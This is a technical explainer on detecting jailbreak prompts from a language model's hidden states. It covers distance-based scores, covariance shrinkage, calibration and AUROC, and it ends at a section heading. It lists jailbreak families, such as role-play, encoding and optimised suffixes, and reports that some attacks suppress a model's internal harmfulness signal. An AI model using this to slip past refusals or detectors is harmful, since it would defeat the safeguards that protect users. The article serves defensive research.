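# Detecting harmful prompts and jailbreaks from a language model's hidden states

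## What these detectors look at and how they are judged

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Developers train the chat versions to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) lists several ways to catch them: rules that match known attack patterns, supervised classifiers that sort prompts, anomaly detectors that flag unusual inputs, checks on the model's answer, and methods that read signals inside the model.

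Distance-based detectors are among the methods that use a model's internal signals. As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The detector compares these with the hidden states the same model produced for prompts known to be harmless or harmful. It flags the new prompt if its hidden states are far from those of the harmless examples or close to those of the harmful ones.

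### One prompt on its way through a model

When a user asks "How do I make a cake?", the model's software first splits the question into about seven tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A chat system then adds a few tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, the model's successive processing steps. Each layer updates every token's vector in two ways. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update, with some technical details left out, as a sum:

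h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + f(i, ℓ)

Here h(i, ℓ) is the vector for token i after layer ℓ, called its hidden state or activation. At that layer, attention adds a(i, ℓ) and the feed-forward network adds f(i, ℓ). According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), early layers mostly capture local patterns such as syntax, while deeper layers capture more of the meaning and the task.

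Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, follows the widely used Llama design and has 32 layers, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. A detector that uses every layer therefore has 131,072 numbers per prompt, even if it keeps only one token.

Detectors usually use the hidden state of the prompt's final token, called the last-token state. In models of this type, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the state at "How" contains nothing about cake, and only the last position has access to the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to choose the first token of its answer. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and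 colleagues (2026) treat the last-token state as a compact summary of the prompt that already encodes how the model will respond. Because the model has not yet written any of its answer, an operator can still block the prompt or send it to a slower check.

### Four kinds of prompt

"How do I make a cake?" is an ordinary prompt. "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" is a harmless lookalike. The user wants a cake, but the word "bomb" also appears in dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues use this example and another, "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" "Tell me how to make a bomb" is a plainly worded harmful request, which a well-trained chat model refuses. A jailbreak might phrase the same request as a question for a fictional character who has no rules.

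A good detector allows the ordinary prompt and the lookalike, and flags both the plain request and the jailbreak. Wording is a poor guide because the lookalike shares its vocabulary with the harmful request, while a well-made jailbreak may share very little. A filter that searches for the word "bomb" would block the cake prompt and could miss the jailbreak.

Studies test detectors on different harmful prompts, which affects how comparable their results are. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tests a detector on the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench, a public collection of plainly worded requests. Zhang and colleagues also start from AdvBench, but use ten methods to turn its requests into jailbreaks. Their test is harder, and a detector that scores well on the plain requests may not score well on the jailbreaks.

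Jailbreaks come in attack families, sets of prompts made by the same method. The main approaches are these:

- Role-play: the prompt sets up a character or story in which the usual refusals supposedly do not apply.
- Paraphrase: the attacker, often with the help of a second language model, rewords the request until it sounds innocent or persuasive.
- Translation and encoding: the request arrives in a less common language, such as Zulu, or inside computer code.
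- Optimised suffix: a search program finds a string of tokens which, added to the request, makes a compliant answer more probable.
- Many turns: the attacker spreads the request over a conversation.
- Images: part of the attack sits in a picture, for models that accept pictures as well as text.

Zhang and colleagues trace such methods to two weaknesses in safety training. Some attacks exploit the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others use forms of text that appeared in the model's general training but that safety training hardly covered, which is why encodings and rare languages work. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *HiddenDetect* that models that take images are more susceptible to jailbreaks than their text-only counterparts.

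### Why look inside the model

Kadali and Papalexakis state the working hypothesis that jailbreaks produce distinct, detectable patterns in the hidden states, whatever the model goes on to output. Intuitively, a disguised request must still be intelligible to the model. To give a useful answer, the model must represent what the user wants in some form, and that representation may resemble the one it forms for the undisguised request.

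In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues looked for two directions in the space of hidden states, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. (A common way to find such a direction is to subtract the average hidden state of harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.) They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to its hidden states changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not, so the two directions have different effects. The researchers also found that certain jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. A detector could use that remaining signal to catch these jailbreaks even when the model is about to comply.

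Some jailbreaks also suppress the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. With DAN, a role-play attack, the harmfulness signal remained and the refusal signal dropped, much as Zhao and colleagues would predict. PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal. CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code, suppressed both signals and left the prompts close to harmless ones. With PAIR and CodeAttack, the harmfulness signal came back only while the model was writing its answer, which is too late for a detector that acts before the first word. With CodeAttack, it came back weakly.

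This result limits the hope but does not rule it out, because Chua and colleagues measured only two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A prompt that looks harmless along those two may still lie far from harmless prompts along others, which would have to be tested by experiment.

The other attraction is that these detectors add little computation. The model has to compute its hidden states anyway to answer, so the detector only adds the comparison. Llorente-Saguer timed this on a laptop graphics card with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers and 896 numbers per hidden state. Reading a prompt took 20.7 milliseconds on average and scoring it took 0.43 milliseconds, about two per cent extra. That scoring rule needs little more than one multiplication of two vectors, and a method that searches a large store of examples will take longer.

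Using such a detector requires access to the model's hidden states. A company that runs its own model has this access, as does anyone who has downloaded an open one. A business that uses a model only through a provider's text interface cannot install the detector, though it can still screen the text of prompts and answers.

### One-class and contrastive detectors

Every detector in this family needs a reference set, the stored hidden states of known prompts. The detectors fall into two groups, depending on what their reference sets contain.

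A one-class detector learns only from harmless prompts and flags any prompt that lies far from them. Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy, for example, takes 200 harmless instructions, finds the main direction in which their last-token hidden states vary, and records the angles that the states of harmless prompts typically make with that direction. A new prompt gets a high score if its angle is unusually large or small. The operator needs no harmful examples and doesn't have to guess what the next attack will look like, but the detector may also flag harmless prompts that are merely unusual.

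A contrastive detector stores harmful prompts as well as harmless ones and compares a new prompt's distance to each group. In principle, this lets it distinguish unusual prompts from harmful ones, but the result depends on which harmful examples the operator collected. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a one-class detector for models that read images. Adding unsafe examples did not consistently improve this detector in tests. The paper explains that such examples can bias a detector towards particular attacks.

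Zhang and colleagues' detector, MTK, combines the contrastive and one-class approaches. It stores 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, none of them jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt and records how far down the list the nearest harmless ones appear. This comparison is contrastive. The final step is one-class because it checks whether the resulting sequence of ranks is unusual compared with those that harmless prompts produce.

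### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Every detector gives each prompt a score, and by the usual convention a higher score means the prompt is more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt that scores above it. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks flagged at that threshold. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts flagged at the same threshold.

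In this made-up example, the table shows a detector's results on ten prompts at three thresholds. Five prompts are attacks, which here include the plainly worded request, and five are harmless.

| Prompt | Kind | Score | Threshold 8 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | attack | 9.1 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Plainly worded harmful request | attack | 8.4 | alarm | alarm | alarm |
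| "How to make a bomb-shaped cake?" | harmless | 7.2 | – | alarm | alarm |
| Jailbreak with optimised suffix | attack | 6.8 | – | alarm | alarm |
| Translated jailbreak | attack | 5.5 | – | alarm | alarm |
| "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" | harmless | 4.9 | – | – | alarm |
| Paraphrased jailbreak | attack | 4.1 | – | – | alarm |
| "How do I make a cake?" | harmless | 3.0 | – | – | – |
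| "Put this menu into French." | harmless | 2.2 | – | – | – |
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | harmless | 1.4 | – | – | – |
| **Detection rate** | | | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| **False-alarm rate** | | | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

A threshold of 8 blocks no harmless questions but misses three attacks. Lowering it to 4 catches every attack but also blocks two harmless questions. No threshold classifies all ten prompts correctly, because the question about a bomb-shaped cake scores higher than three of the attacks.

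The standard measure that does not depend on the threshold is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. The five attacks and five harmless prompts in the table form 25 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones no operator would tolerate, a detector with a high AUROC can still detect attacks poorly at the threshold actually used.

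In practice, operators do not know how future attacks will score, so they set the threshold using harmless prompts alone. To do this, which is called calibration, they choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, run the detector on a sample of harmless prompts, and place the threshold where only that share of the sample scores higher. Zhang and colleagues calibrate some of their comparisons on 200 harmless prompts at 5 per cent, so the threshold depends on about ten of the highest-scoring prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, used a calibration sample of the same size and estimated that chance alone could raise the real false-alarm rate to about 9 per cent.

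Tehabsim and colleagues report results at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, to allow comparison with earlier work, and at 1 per cent, which they consider closer to what a deployed system needs. A low rate matters because harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is an attack. A detector with a 95 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch 950 attacks but also stop 49,950 harmless prompts, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be for real attacks. With the same detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it would stop 9,990 harmless prompts, still about ten for every attack caught.

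## How distance scores are computed

The scores in the table above are invented. Most of the formulas that real detectors use come from older research on classifiers, programs that sort images or sentences into fixed classes. Researchers used these formulas to detect inputs that belonged to none of the classes. Jailbreak detectors use the same formulas, with harmless prompts in place of the known classes. Below, h is a new prompt's last-token state at one chosen layer.

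### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest way to measure how far a prompt lies from harmless ones is to average the harmless hidden states and take the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from that average to h. But harmless prompts vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a deviation of 2 may be routine in one direction and very rare in another. Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring each deviation in units of the group's own spread in that direction. The computation has three steps:

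1. Average the hidden states of the reference prompts to get the mean, μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, S. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the square of its spread (standard deviation). The other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Invert S and compute the distance:

d(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) )

Suppose each hidden state had only two coordinates, and that across harmless prompts these were uncorrelated, with mean (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The covariance matrix S would then have 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean would be √(9/4) = 1.5 for the point (3, 0) and √(4/0.25) = 4 for the point (0, 2). The second point is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is much more unusual because harmless prompts vary much less along the second coordinate.

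The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix matter when coordinates rise and fall together. If two coordinates each had a spread of 1 and their correlation were 0.8, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both be 1.41 from the mean in plain distance, but their Mahalanobis distances would be 1.05 and 3.16. The second point would be farther because a prompt that is high on one coordinate is usually high on the other.

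In this field, the method was first used on images. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) computed a mean for each class of training images and one covariance matrix pooled over all classes. They scored a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean. With a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, this score detected images from a different dataset better than Euclidean distance or the network's confidence in its answer did.

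Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) applied the score to text in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. Their classifiers sorted requests to a dialogue system by what the user wanted, and they used the score to detect requests that the system did not cover. On a collection with 150 kinds of request, Mahalanobis distance in the language model RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the classifier's confidence. They also describe a version for data without class labels, which measures the distance to the mean of all known requests. A one-class jailbreak detector with a single Gaussian (the bell-shaped distribution defined by a mean and a covariance matrix) uses the same method, with harmless prompts as the known requests.

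### Too few prompts for the covariance matrix

A covariance matrix for hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, but a reference set may contain only a few hundred prompts. Two hundred prompts can vary around their mean in at most 199 directions. The matrix therefore has zero variance in at least 3,897 directions, although further harmless prompts would vary there too. It has no inverse, because inverting it would require dividing by zero.

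One workaround is to use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero spreads and leaves the zeros as they are. *Igeood* (2022), describing Lee and colleagues' method, notes that the estimated matrix often has directions with zero spread, and that the pseudo-inverse then replaces the inverse. The formula now gives a number, but deviations in those directions add nothing to it, so a prompt could differ from every reference prompt in thousands of them and still get an ordinary score.

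With only slightly more prompts than coordinates, the inverse exists but is unreliable. A small sample tends to understate the smallest spreads, and inversion turns these into the largest weights. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted Gaussians to hidden states of 768 numbers and used them to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 training sentences, or some 15,000 tokens, which is roughly 20 vectors per coordinate. The paper used every token, whereas a jailbreak detector usually gets one last-token state per prompt, so the same ratio would require about 80,000 prompts for 4,096 coordinates. This is only a rough guide to how much data is enough, since the task was different and tokens from the same sentence are not independent.

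Shrinkage makes a small sample usable by mixing the estimated matrix with a much simpler one:

S′ = (1 − λ) S + λ v I

Here v is the average variance over all coordinates, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has variance at least λv, so the inverse exists. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the version by the statisticians Ledoit and Wolf, which computes λ from the data. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a related "ridge-type" estimate of the inverse.

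In the two-coordinate example, v is 2.125. With λ = 0.2, the variances change from 4 and 0.25 to 3.625 and 0.625, and the distances of the two points change from 1.5 and 4 to 1.58 and 2.53. The point (0, 2) is still the more unusual of the two, but by a smaller margin. At λ = 1, the score ignores the group's shape and equals Euclidean distance divided by a constant. Shrinkage therefore makes the score more stable but reduces the sensitivity that made Mahalanobis distance attractive.

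Projection addresses the same problem by replacing the 4,096 numbers with a shorter list. The standard method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the reference vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The detector keeps only each vector's coordinates along the first few dozen or few hundred directions. The two remedies are easy to combine. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a detector that monitors the hidden states while the model writes its answer. It applies PCA to the states, fits one Gaussian to harmless states and another to harmful ones, and shrinks both covariance matrices.

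PCA selects directions by variance alone. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a direction with little overall variation, PCA may discard it. Hua and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to reduce 4,096 numbers to 256. The training pulls prompts from the same dataset together and pushes prompts from different datasets apart, up to a set distance. It also pushes the average harmful prompt away from the average harmless one. Hua and colleagues then fit a separate Gaussian to each of six training datasets. They still need shrinkage because the smallest dataset has only 150 prompts, fewer than the 256 coordinates.

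In Hua and colleagues' tests on models that read images, the choice of projection clearly affected detection. For the Mahalanobis detector on LLaVA, AUROC was 0.950 with all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, 0.962 after PCA to 256 and 0.986 after the learned projection. On InternVL the figures were 0.810, 0.832 and 0.950. But the learned projection is a neural network that needs labelled harmful prompts for training, and it partly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones before the detector measures any distance. The good results are therefore partly due to that network. Hua and colleagues also report fairly high variance between training runs, which they attribute to fitting about a million parameters on 2,000 prompts.

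### Nearest neighbours

A mean and a covariance matrix describe a single oval cloud. Harmless prompts may instead form separate clusters, with recipes in one place and programming questions in another, and the empty space between them may lie close to the overall mean. Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume any shape, because they compare h with the stored prompts one by one. The basic score is the distance to the k-th closest reference prompt:

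d_k(h) = ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd or mislabelled prompt in the reference set is enough to make a similar attack look harmless. A larger k reduces this risk because a new prompt must be close to k reference prompts to get a short distance. But if k is 50 and the reference set holds only 20 prompts on a subject, every new prompt on that subject gets a long distance, because its fiftieth neighbour belongs to another subject. Hua and colleagues use k = 50, after finding that results changed little between 50 and 100.

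The method first scales every vector to length 1. The squared distance between two scaled vectors is 2 − 2 cos(α), where α is the angle between them, so the closest reference prompts are those whose vectors point in the most similar direction, regardless of their original length.

Searching for neighbours in a network's hidden layers also began with image classifiers. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) wanted to know when to trust a classifier's answer. At each layer, they found the 75 training images whose hidden representations were closest to that of the new image. They then counted the neighbours across all layers whose label disagreed with a proposed answer, and compared this count with the counts for a calibration set of labelled images. For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. If 60 of them disagree with the answer, and only 15 of 750 calibration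 images have 60 or more disagreeing neighbours, the answer's credibility is 15/750, or 0.02. A score this low means that the training data hardly support the answer, and the image may be manipulated or unlike the training images.

That procedure uses distances to find the neighbours and then discards them. Zhang and colleagues do something similar in MTK, which sorts its 1,600 stored prompts by distance. The basic quantity at each layer ℓ is the rank of the nearest harmless prompt:

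r(ℓ) = position of the first harmless prompt in the sorted list

To reduce the influence of outliers, MTK averages the distance ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the ten closest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If the ten closest are harmful and the next ten are harmless, it is 15.5. A 32-layer model yields a sequence of 32 averages for each prompt. MTK passes this sequence to an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that repeatedly splits the data at random values. A sequence counts as anomalous if it is isolated after only a few splits.

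Zhang and colleagues prefer ranks to raw hidden states because raw states depend on the particular model's internal coordinates, and they expect neighbourhoods to be more stable. Ranks also make layers comparable, because they stay the same even if all distances at one layer are ten times those at another. However, ranks don't measure absolute distance, so a prompt that is extremely far from all 1,600 references but slightly closer to the harmless ones can still get the perfect value of 5.5. The method also requires storing about 210 million numbers, since each of the 1,600 reference prompts has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers.

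### Subspace scores

PCA can also supply the score itself. The detector keeps the first m components of the harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix U and measures how much of the new vector they fail to account for:

r(h) = ‖ (h − μ) − U Uᵀ (h − μ) ‖

This length is the residual. In the two-coordinate example, with only the first direction kept, the point (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and the point (0, 2) has a residual of 2. The point (100, 0) also has a residual of 0, although it lies 50 spreads from the mean. The residual shows whether a prompt has left the space in which harmless prompts vary, but not how far it has moved within that space. Mahalanobis distance with a pseudo-inverse measures movement within the space and misses any departure from it, so the two scores complement each other.

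The operator has to set the residual threshold on harmless prompts other than the reference prompts. If a detector keeps all 199 directions from 200 reference prompts, each of those prompts has a residual of exactly zero, while nearly every new prompt has a positive one. A threshold set on the reference prompts would therefore flag almost every new prompt.

Llorente-Saguer's LatentBiopsy computes its angle from the first component alone, a vector c of length 1:

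θ(h) = arccos( h · c / ‖h‖ )

It then fits a Gaussian to the angles of the reference prompts and scores a new prompt by the negative logarithm of its probability density. Up to constants, this score is the squared number of standard deviations between the new angle and the average harmless one. It uses angles because hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, and an angle does not depend on length.

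Llorente-Saguer justifies flagging deviations in both directions with results from two small Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, harmful prompts had larger angles than harmless ones, averaging about 103 degrees against 67. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they had smaller angles, averaging about 77 degrees against 104. He interprets this as an opposite arrangement in the two model families, but a simpler explanation may be that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The software may return either c or −c, and switching between them changes every angle θ to 180° − θ. With the opposite sign, Qwen3.5 would show 77 degrees for harmful prompts and 113 for harmless ones, the same order as Qwen2.5. The choice of sign doesn't affect the detector, because its symmetric score is the same either way.

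### Contrastive scores and the likelihood ratio

All the scores so far, apart from the rank, need only harmless prompts. A contrastive score subtracts a distance to harmful examples. Hua and colleagues' Mahalanobis version is

s(h) = (distance to the nearest harmless group) − (distance to the nearest harmful group)

where each group is one training dataset with its own mean and covariance matrix. If a prompt lies at distances 4, 5 and 6.5 from the three harmless groups and at 2.5, 3 and 7 from the three harmful ones, its score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A higher score means that the prompt is relatively closer to harmful examples. The nearest-neighbour version subtracts the distance to the k-th harmful neighbour from the distance to the k-th harmless neighbour.

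Grouping by dataset is convenient, but other groupings may work better. When Hua and colleagues used a clustering program to form the groups, eight harmless clusters and one harmful cluster gave the best accuracy on LLaVA, 92.2 per cent compared with 91 per cent for the dataset groups. They kept the dataset groups for their main results because they had used the test data to find the best number of clusters.

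Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Suppose the probability density of hidden states is known for both harmful and harmless prompts. The likelihood ratio of a hidden state h is its density among harmful prompts divided by its density among harmless ones. According to the lemma, flagging prompts whose ratio exceeds a threshold gives the highest possible detection rate for any fixed false-alarm rate.

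The link to distances comes from the formula for a Gaussian, which Li and colleagues write out. For hidden states with D coordinates,

−log p(h) = ½ d(h)² + ½ log|S| + ½ D log(2π)

The determinant |S| measures how large a volume the group's cloud fills. With the subscript 0 for the harmless group and 1 for the harmful one, subtraction gives

log [ p₁(h) / p₀(h) ] = ½ (d₀² − d₁²) + ½ (log|S₀| − log|S₁|)

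Hua and colleagues' score is d₀ − d₁. It doesn't always put prompts in the same order as the true ratio, because it uses plain distances instead of squared ones and leaves out the determinants. Their description of the score as "monotonically related" to the ratio is therefore not quite right. The table shows the effect of squaring on two invented prompts, for groups with equal determinants.

| Prompt | Distance to harmless group | Distance to harmful group | Contrastive score | Log-likelihood ratio |
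|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| B | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 7.68 |

The contrastive score ranks A as more suspicious, while the likelihood ratio ranks B far higher, because d₀² − d₁² = (d₀ − d₁)(d₀ + d₁). The two measures always agree on which group is closer, but they can order prompts differently when the sum of the distances varies. This order matters because an operator who calibrates to a chosen false-alarm rate will rarely end up with a threshold of exactly zero. The unsquared contrastive score still has an advantage. Prompt B is far from both groups, where a Gaussian fitted to a few hundred prompts is least reliable, and squaring the distances gives such prompts very large scores.

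The determinants can matter even more. With one harmless and one harmful group, they add the same constant to every prompt's score, which calibration corrects for, but with several groups the constants differ. If two groups have 256 coordinates and one is twice as spread out as the other in every direction, half the difference in their log-determinants is 256 × log 2, or about 177. At equal Mahalanobis distance, the prompt's density is then e¹⁷⁷ times higher under the compact group. The group with the smallest distance may therefore not be the one under which the prompt has the highest density, and no single threshold can correct for that.

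The nearest-neighbour score also differs from the log-likelihood ratio. If r is the distance to the k-th neighbour, the estimated density is proportional to 1/rᴰ, so the log-likelihood ratio depends on the quotient r₀/r₁. Hua and colleagues instead use the difference r₀ − r₁, arguing that because the logarithm is monotonic, a score that separates the distances will also separate their logarithms. But the difference and the quotient can rank two prompts in opposite orders. Distances of 0.2 and 0.1 have a difference of 0.1 and a quotient of 2, while distances of 1.0 and 0.8 have a larger difference, 0.2, and a smaller quotient, 1.25.

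These scores do not inherit the optimality of the likelihood ratio. They may still detect attacks well, but that has to be tested by experiment. Even the exact ratio would be optimal only for attacks that resemble the harmful reference prompts, since those prompts determine p₁.

### When a distance detector is a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. It looks quite unlike a comparison of distances to two clouds, but the two coincide if the harmless and harmful groups share one covariance matrix S. The determinants then cancel, and the difference of the squared distances is

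d₀² − d₁² = (h − μ₀)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ₀) − (h − μ₁)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ₁)

Multiplying out each part produces the term hᵀ S⁻¹ h twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels, and it was the only term in which h appeared squared. What remains is

d₀² − d₁² = w · h + b

with w = 2 S⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀) and b = μ₀ᵀ S⁻¹ μ₀ − μ₁ᵀ S⁻¹ μ₁.

In the two-coordinate example, if the harmful mean is at (2, 1) and both groups have spreads of 2 and 0.5, then w is (1, 8), b is −5, and the score of a point (x, y) is x + 8y − 5. The point (0, 2) scores 11, which is its squared distance from the harmless mean (16) minus its squared distance from the harmful mean (5). The second coordinate gets eight times the weight of the first because both groups vary much less along it, even though their means are only half as far apart there. As the shrinkage λ approaches 1, the direction of w approaches that of the difference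 between the two means, which is the usual way to compute a "harmfulness direction".

In 2018, Lee and colleagues used this equivalence in reverse. The last step of an ordinary image classifier is linear, and Gaussians with a shared covariance matrix lead to a classifier of the same form, so they reasoned that a network's hidden representations might be roughly Gaussian within each class. The argument is suggestive, but many other distributions are also compatible with a linear classifier.

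The equivalence means that a jailbreak detector of this kind differs from other linear probes only in how it computes its weights. It uses means and a covariance matrix, whereas a typical probe finds its weights by minimising its errors on labelled examples. Evidence about linear probes is therefore relevant to this detector too. The linear form also takes less compute to run, because it needs 4,096 weights and one constant per layer, while the matrix S⁻¹ has nearly 17 million entries.

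MLPM, the detector by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, is close to a linear probe at each layer. It stores a harmless and a harmful mean for each layer and, to save memory, one covariance matrix for both classes. They name Gaussian discriminant analysis as their method, and its standard form would make each layer exactly a linear probe. But the formula in their paper uses unsquared distances, so a layer matches a linear probe only in its boundary, the flat surface where the two distances are equal. MLPM then combines the layers using learned weights, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

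If each group has its own covariance matrix, as in Hua and colleagues' detector, the squared terms do not cancel and the boundary between harmless and harmful is curved. A one-class Mahalanobis detector flags any prompt outside an ellipsoid around the harmless mean, whereas a linear probe flags only prompts on one side of a flat boundary. In the example above, the point (−100, 0) lies 50 spreads from the harmless mean, so a one-class detector would flag it. Its linear score is −105, which is far more harmless than the harmless mean's score of −5.

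## Why an unusual prompt is not the same as a harmful one

A one-class detector measures how improbable a prompt is among harmless prompts, but the operator needs to know how likely the prompt is to be harmful. Bayes' rule connects the two. Here p₀ and p₁ are again the densities among harmless and harmful prompts:

odds that h is harmful = ( p₁(h) / p₀(h) ) × ( share of harmful prompts / share of harmless prompts )

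A one-class detector estimates only p₀, the density of harmless prompts. A low p₀ raises the odds that a prompt is harmful if p₁, the density of harmful prompts, stays the same, but for many unusual prompts p₁ is low too. A request for a sonnet in Zulu about tide tables is rare among harmless prompts and probably even rarer among harmful ones. The same goes for much source code and many specialist questions. By contrast, "Tell me how to make a bomb" is a short, fluent how-to question like many in the reference set, so the detector may give it a high p₀.

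Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to anomaly detection in general, mostly with image classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They show that even a perfect model of the normal data need not be the best detector. In their example, normal points have mean 0 and outliers have mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring points by their distance from the true mean gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it also flags normal points far to the left, where there are hardly any outliers. Measuring distance from a point infinitely far to the left gives 0.92, the best possible value, although a model centred there describes the normal data very badly.

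### A worked example

Suppose each hidden state is a single number. Harmless prompts have mean 0 and spread 1, and harmful prompts have mean 1.2 and spread 0.2. One harmless prompt, perhaps the Zulu sonnet, has the value 3.5. The one-class and contrastive scores both use Mahalanobis distance.

| Prompt | Position | One-class score | Distance to harmful group | Contrastive score | Log-likelihood ratio |
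|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −16.4 |
| Average harmful prompt | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Odd harmless prompt | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | −8 | −58.4 |

The one-class score ranks the unusual prompt highest, while the contrastive score and the likelihood ratio rank the harmful prompt highest. About 23 per cent of harmless prompts lie farther from the mean than the average harmful prompt.

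The one-class score has an AUROC of 0.76, but a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent requires a threshold of 1.96, and only about 1 harmful prompt in 14,000 scores above that. At the same false-alarm rate, the contrastive score detects about 49 per cent of harmful prompts, practically the same as the exact likelihood ratio. Even the best rule misses about half of them here because the two groups overlap. At 1.2 the likelihood ratio is about 10, so if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a prompt at that position has only about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful.

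With more coordinates, the one-class score can do worse than chance. A group's average squared distance from the harmless mean is the squared distance from the harmless mean to the group's own mean, plus the group's variance summed over all coordinates. If there are 100 uncorrelated coordinates with the same spreads as before, and the means differ by 1.2 in the first coordinate only, the average is 100 for harmless prompts and 1.2² + 100 × 0.2² = 5.44 for harmful ones. Almost every harmful prompt is then closer to the harmless mean than almost every harmless prompt is.

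*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) reports a milder version of this in real text. The detector described each text by nine features of how its hidden states changed from layer to layer, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from harmless texts. On texts of similar length, the AUROC was 0.457 for toxic conversations and 0.444 for hateful tweets. In both cases the harmful group's centre was farther away than the harmless group's, but its spread was smaller. For the tweets, the farther centre added 0.38 to the average squared distance, while the smaller spread reduced it by 2.08. The features still contained some information about harm, since a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.656 and 0.644 on the same features.

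The score ranked jailbreaks and spam in the correct direction, with AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.742, although the jailbreak sample was too small to rule out chance. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. Saghir also found that prompt length can be mistaken for harm. Another score, which measures how hidden states spread and drift, had an AUROC of 0.836 on jailbreaks, but only 0.455 when the prompts compared were of similar length.

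Plainly worded requests can produce much stronger reversals. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted several standard one-class scores to sentence embeddings of 40,000 harmless prompts. These embeddings are vectors from a separate model that places texts of similar meaning close together. A mixture of Gaussians had an AUROC of 0.274 on AdvBench and 0.225 on MaliciousInstruct, another set of direct requests. A nearest-neighbour score had 0.296 and 0.258. Both scores rated a random harmful request as more ordinary than a random harmless prompt roughly three times out of four.

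### What the contrastive score loses

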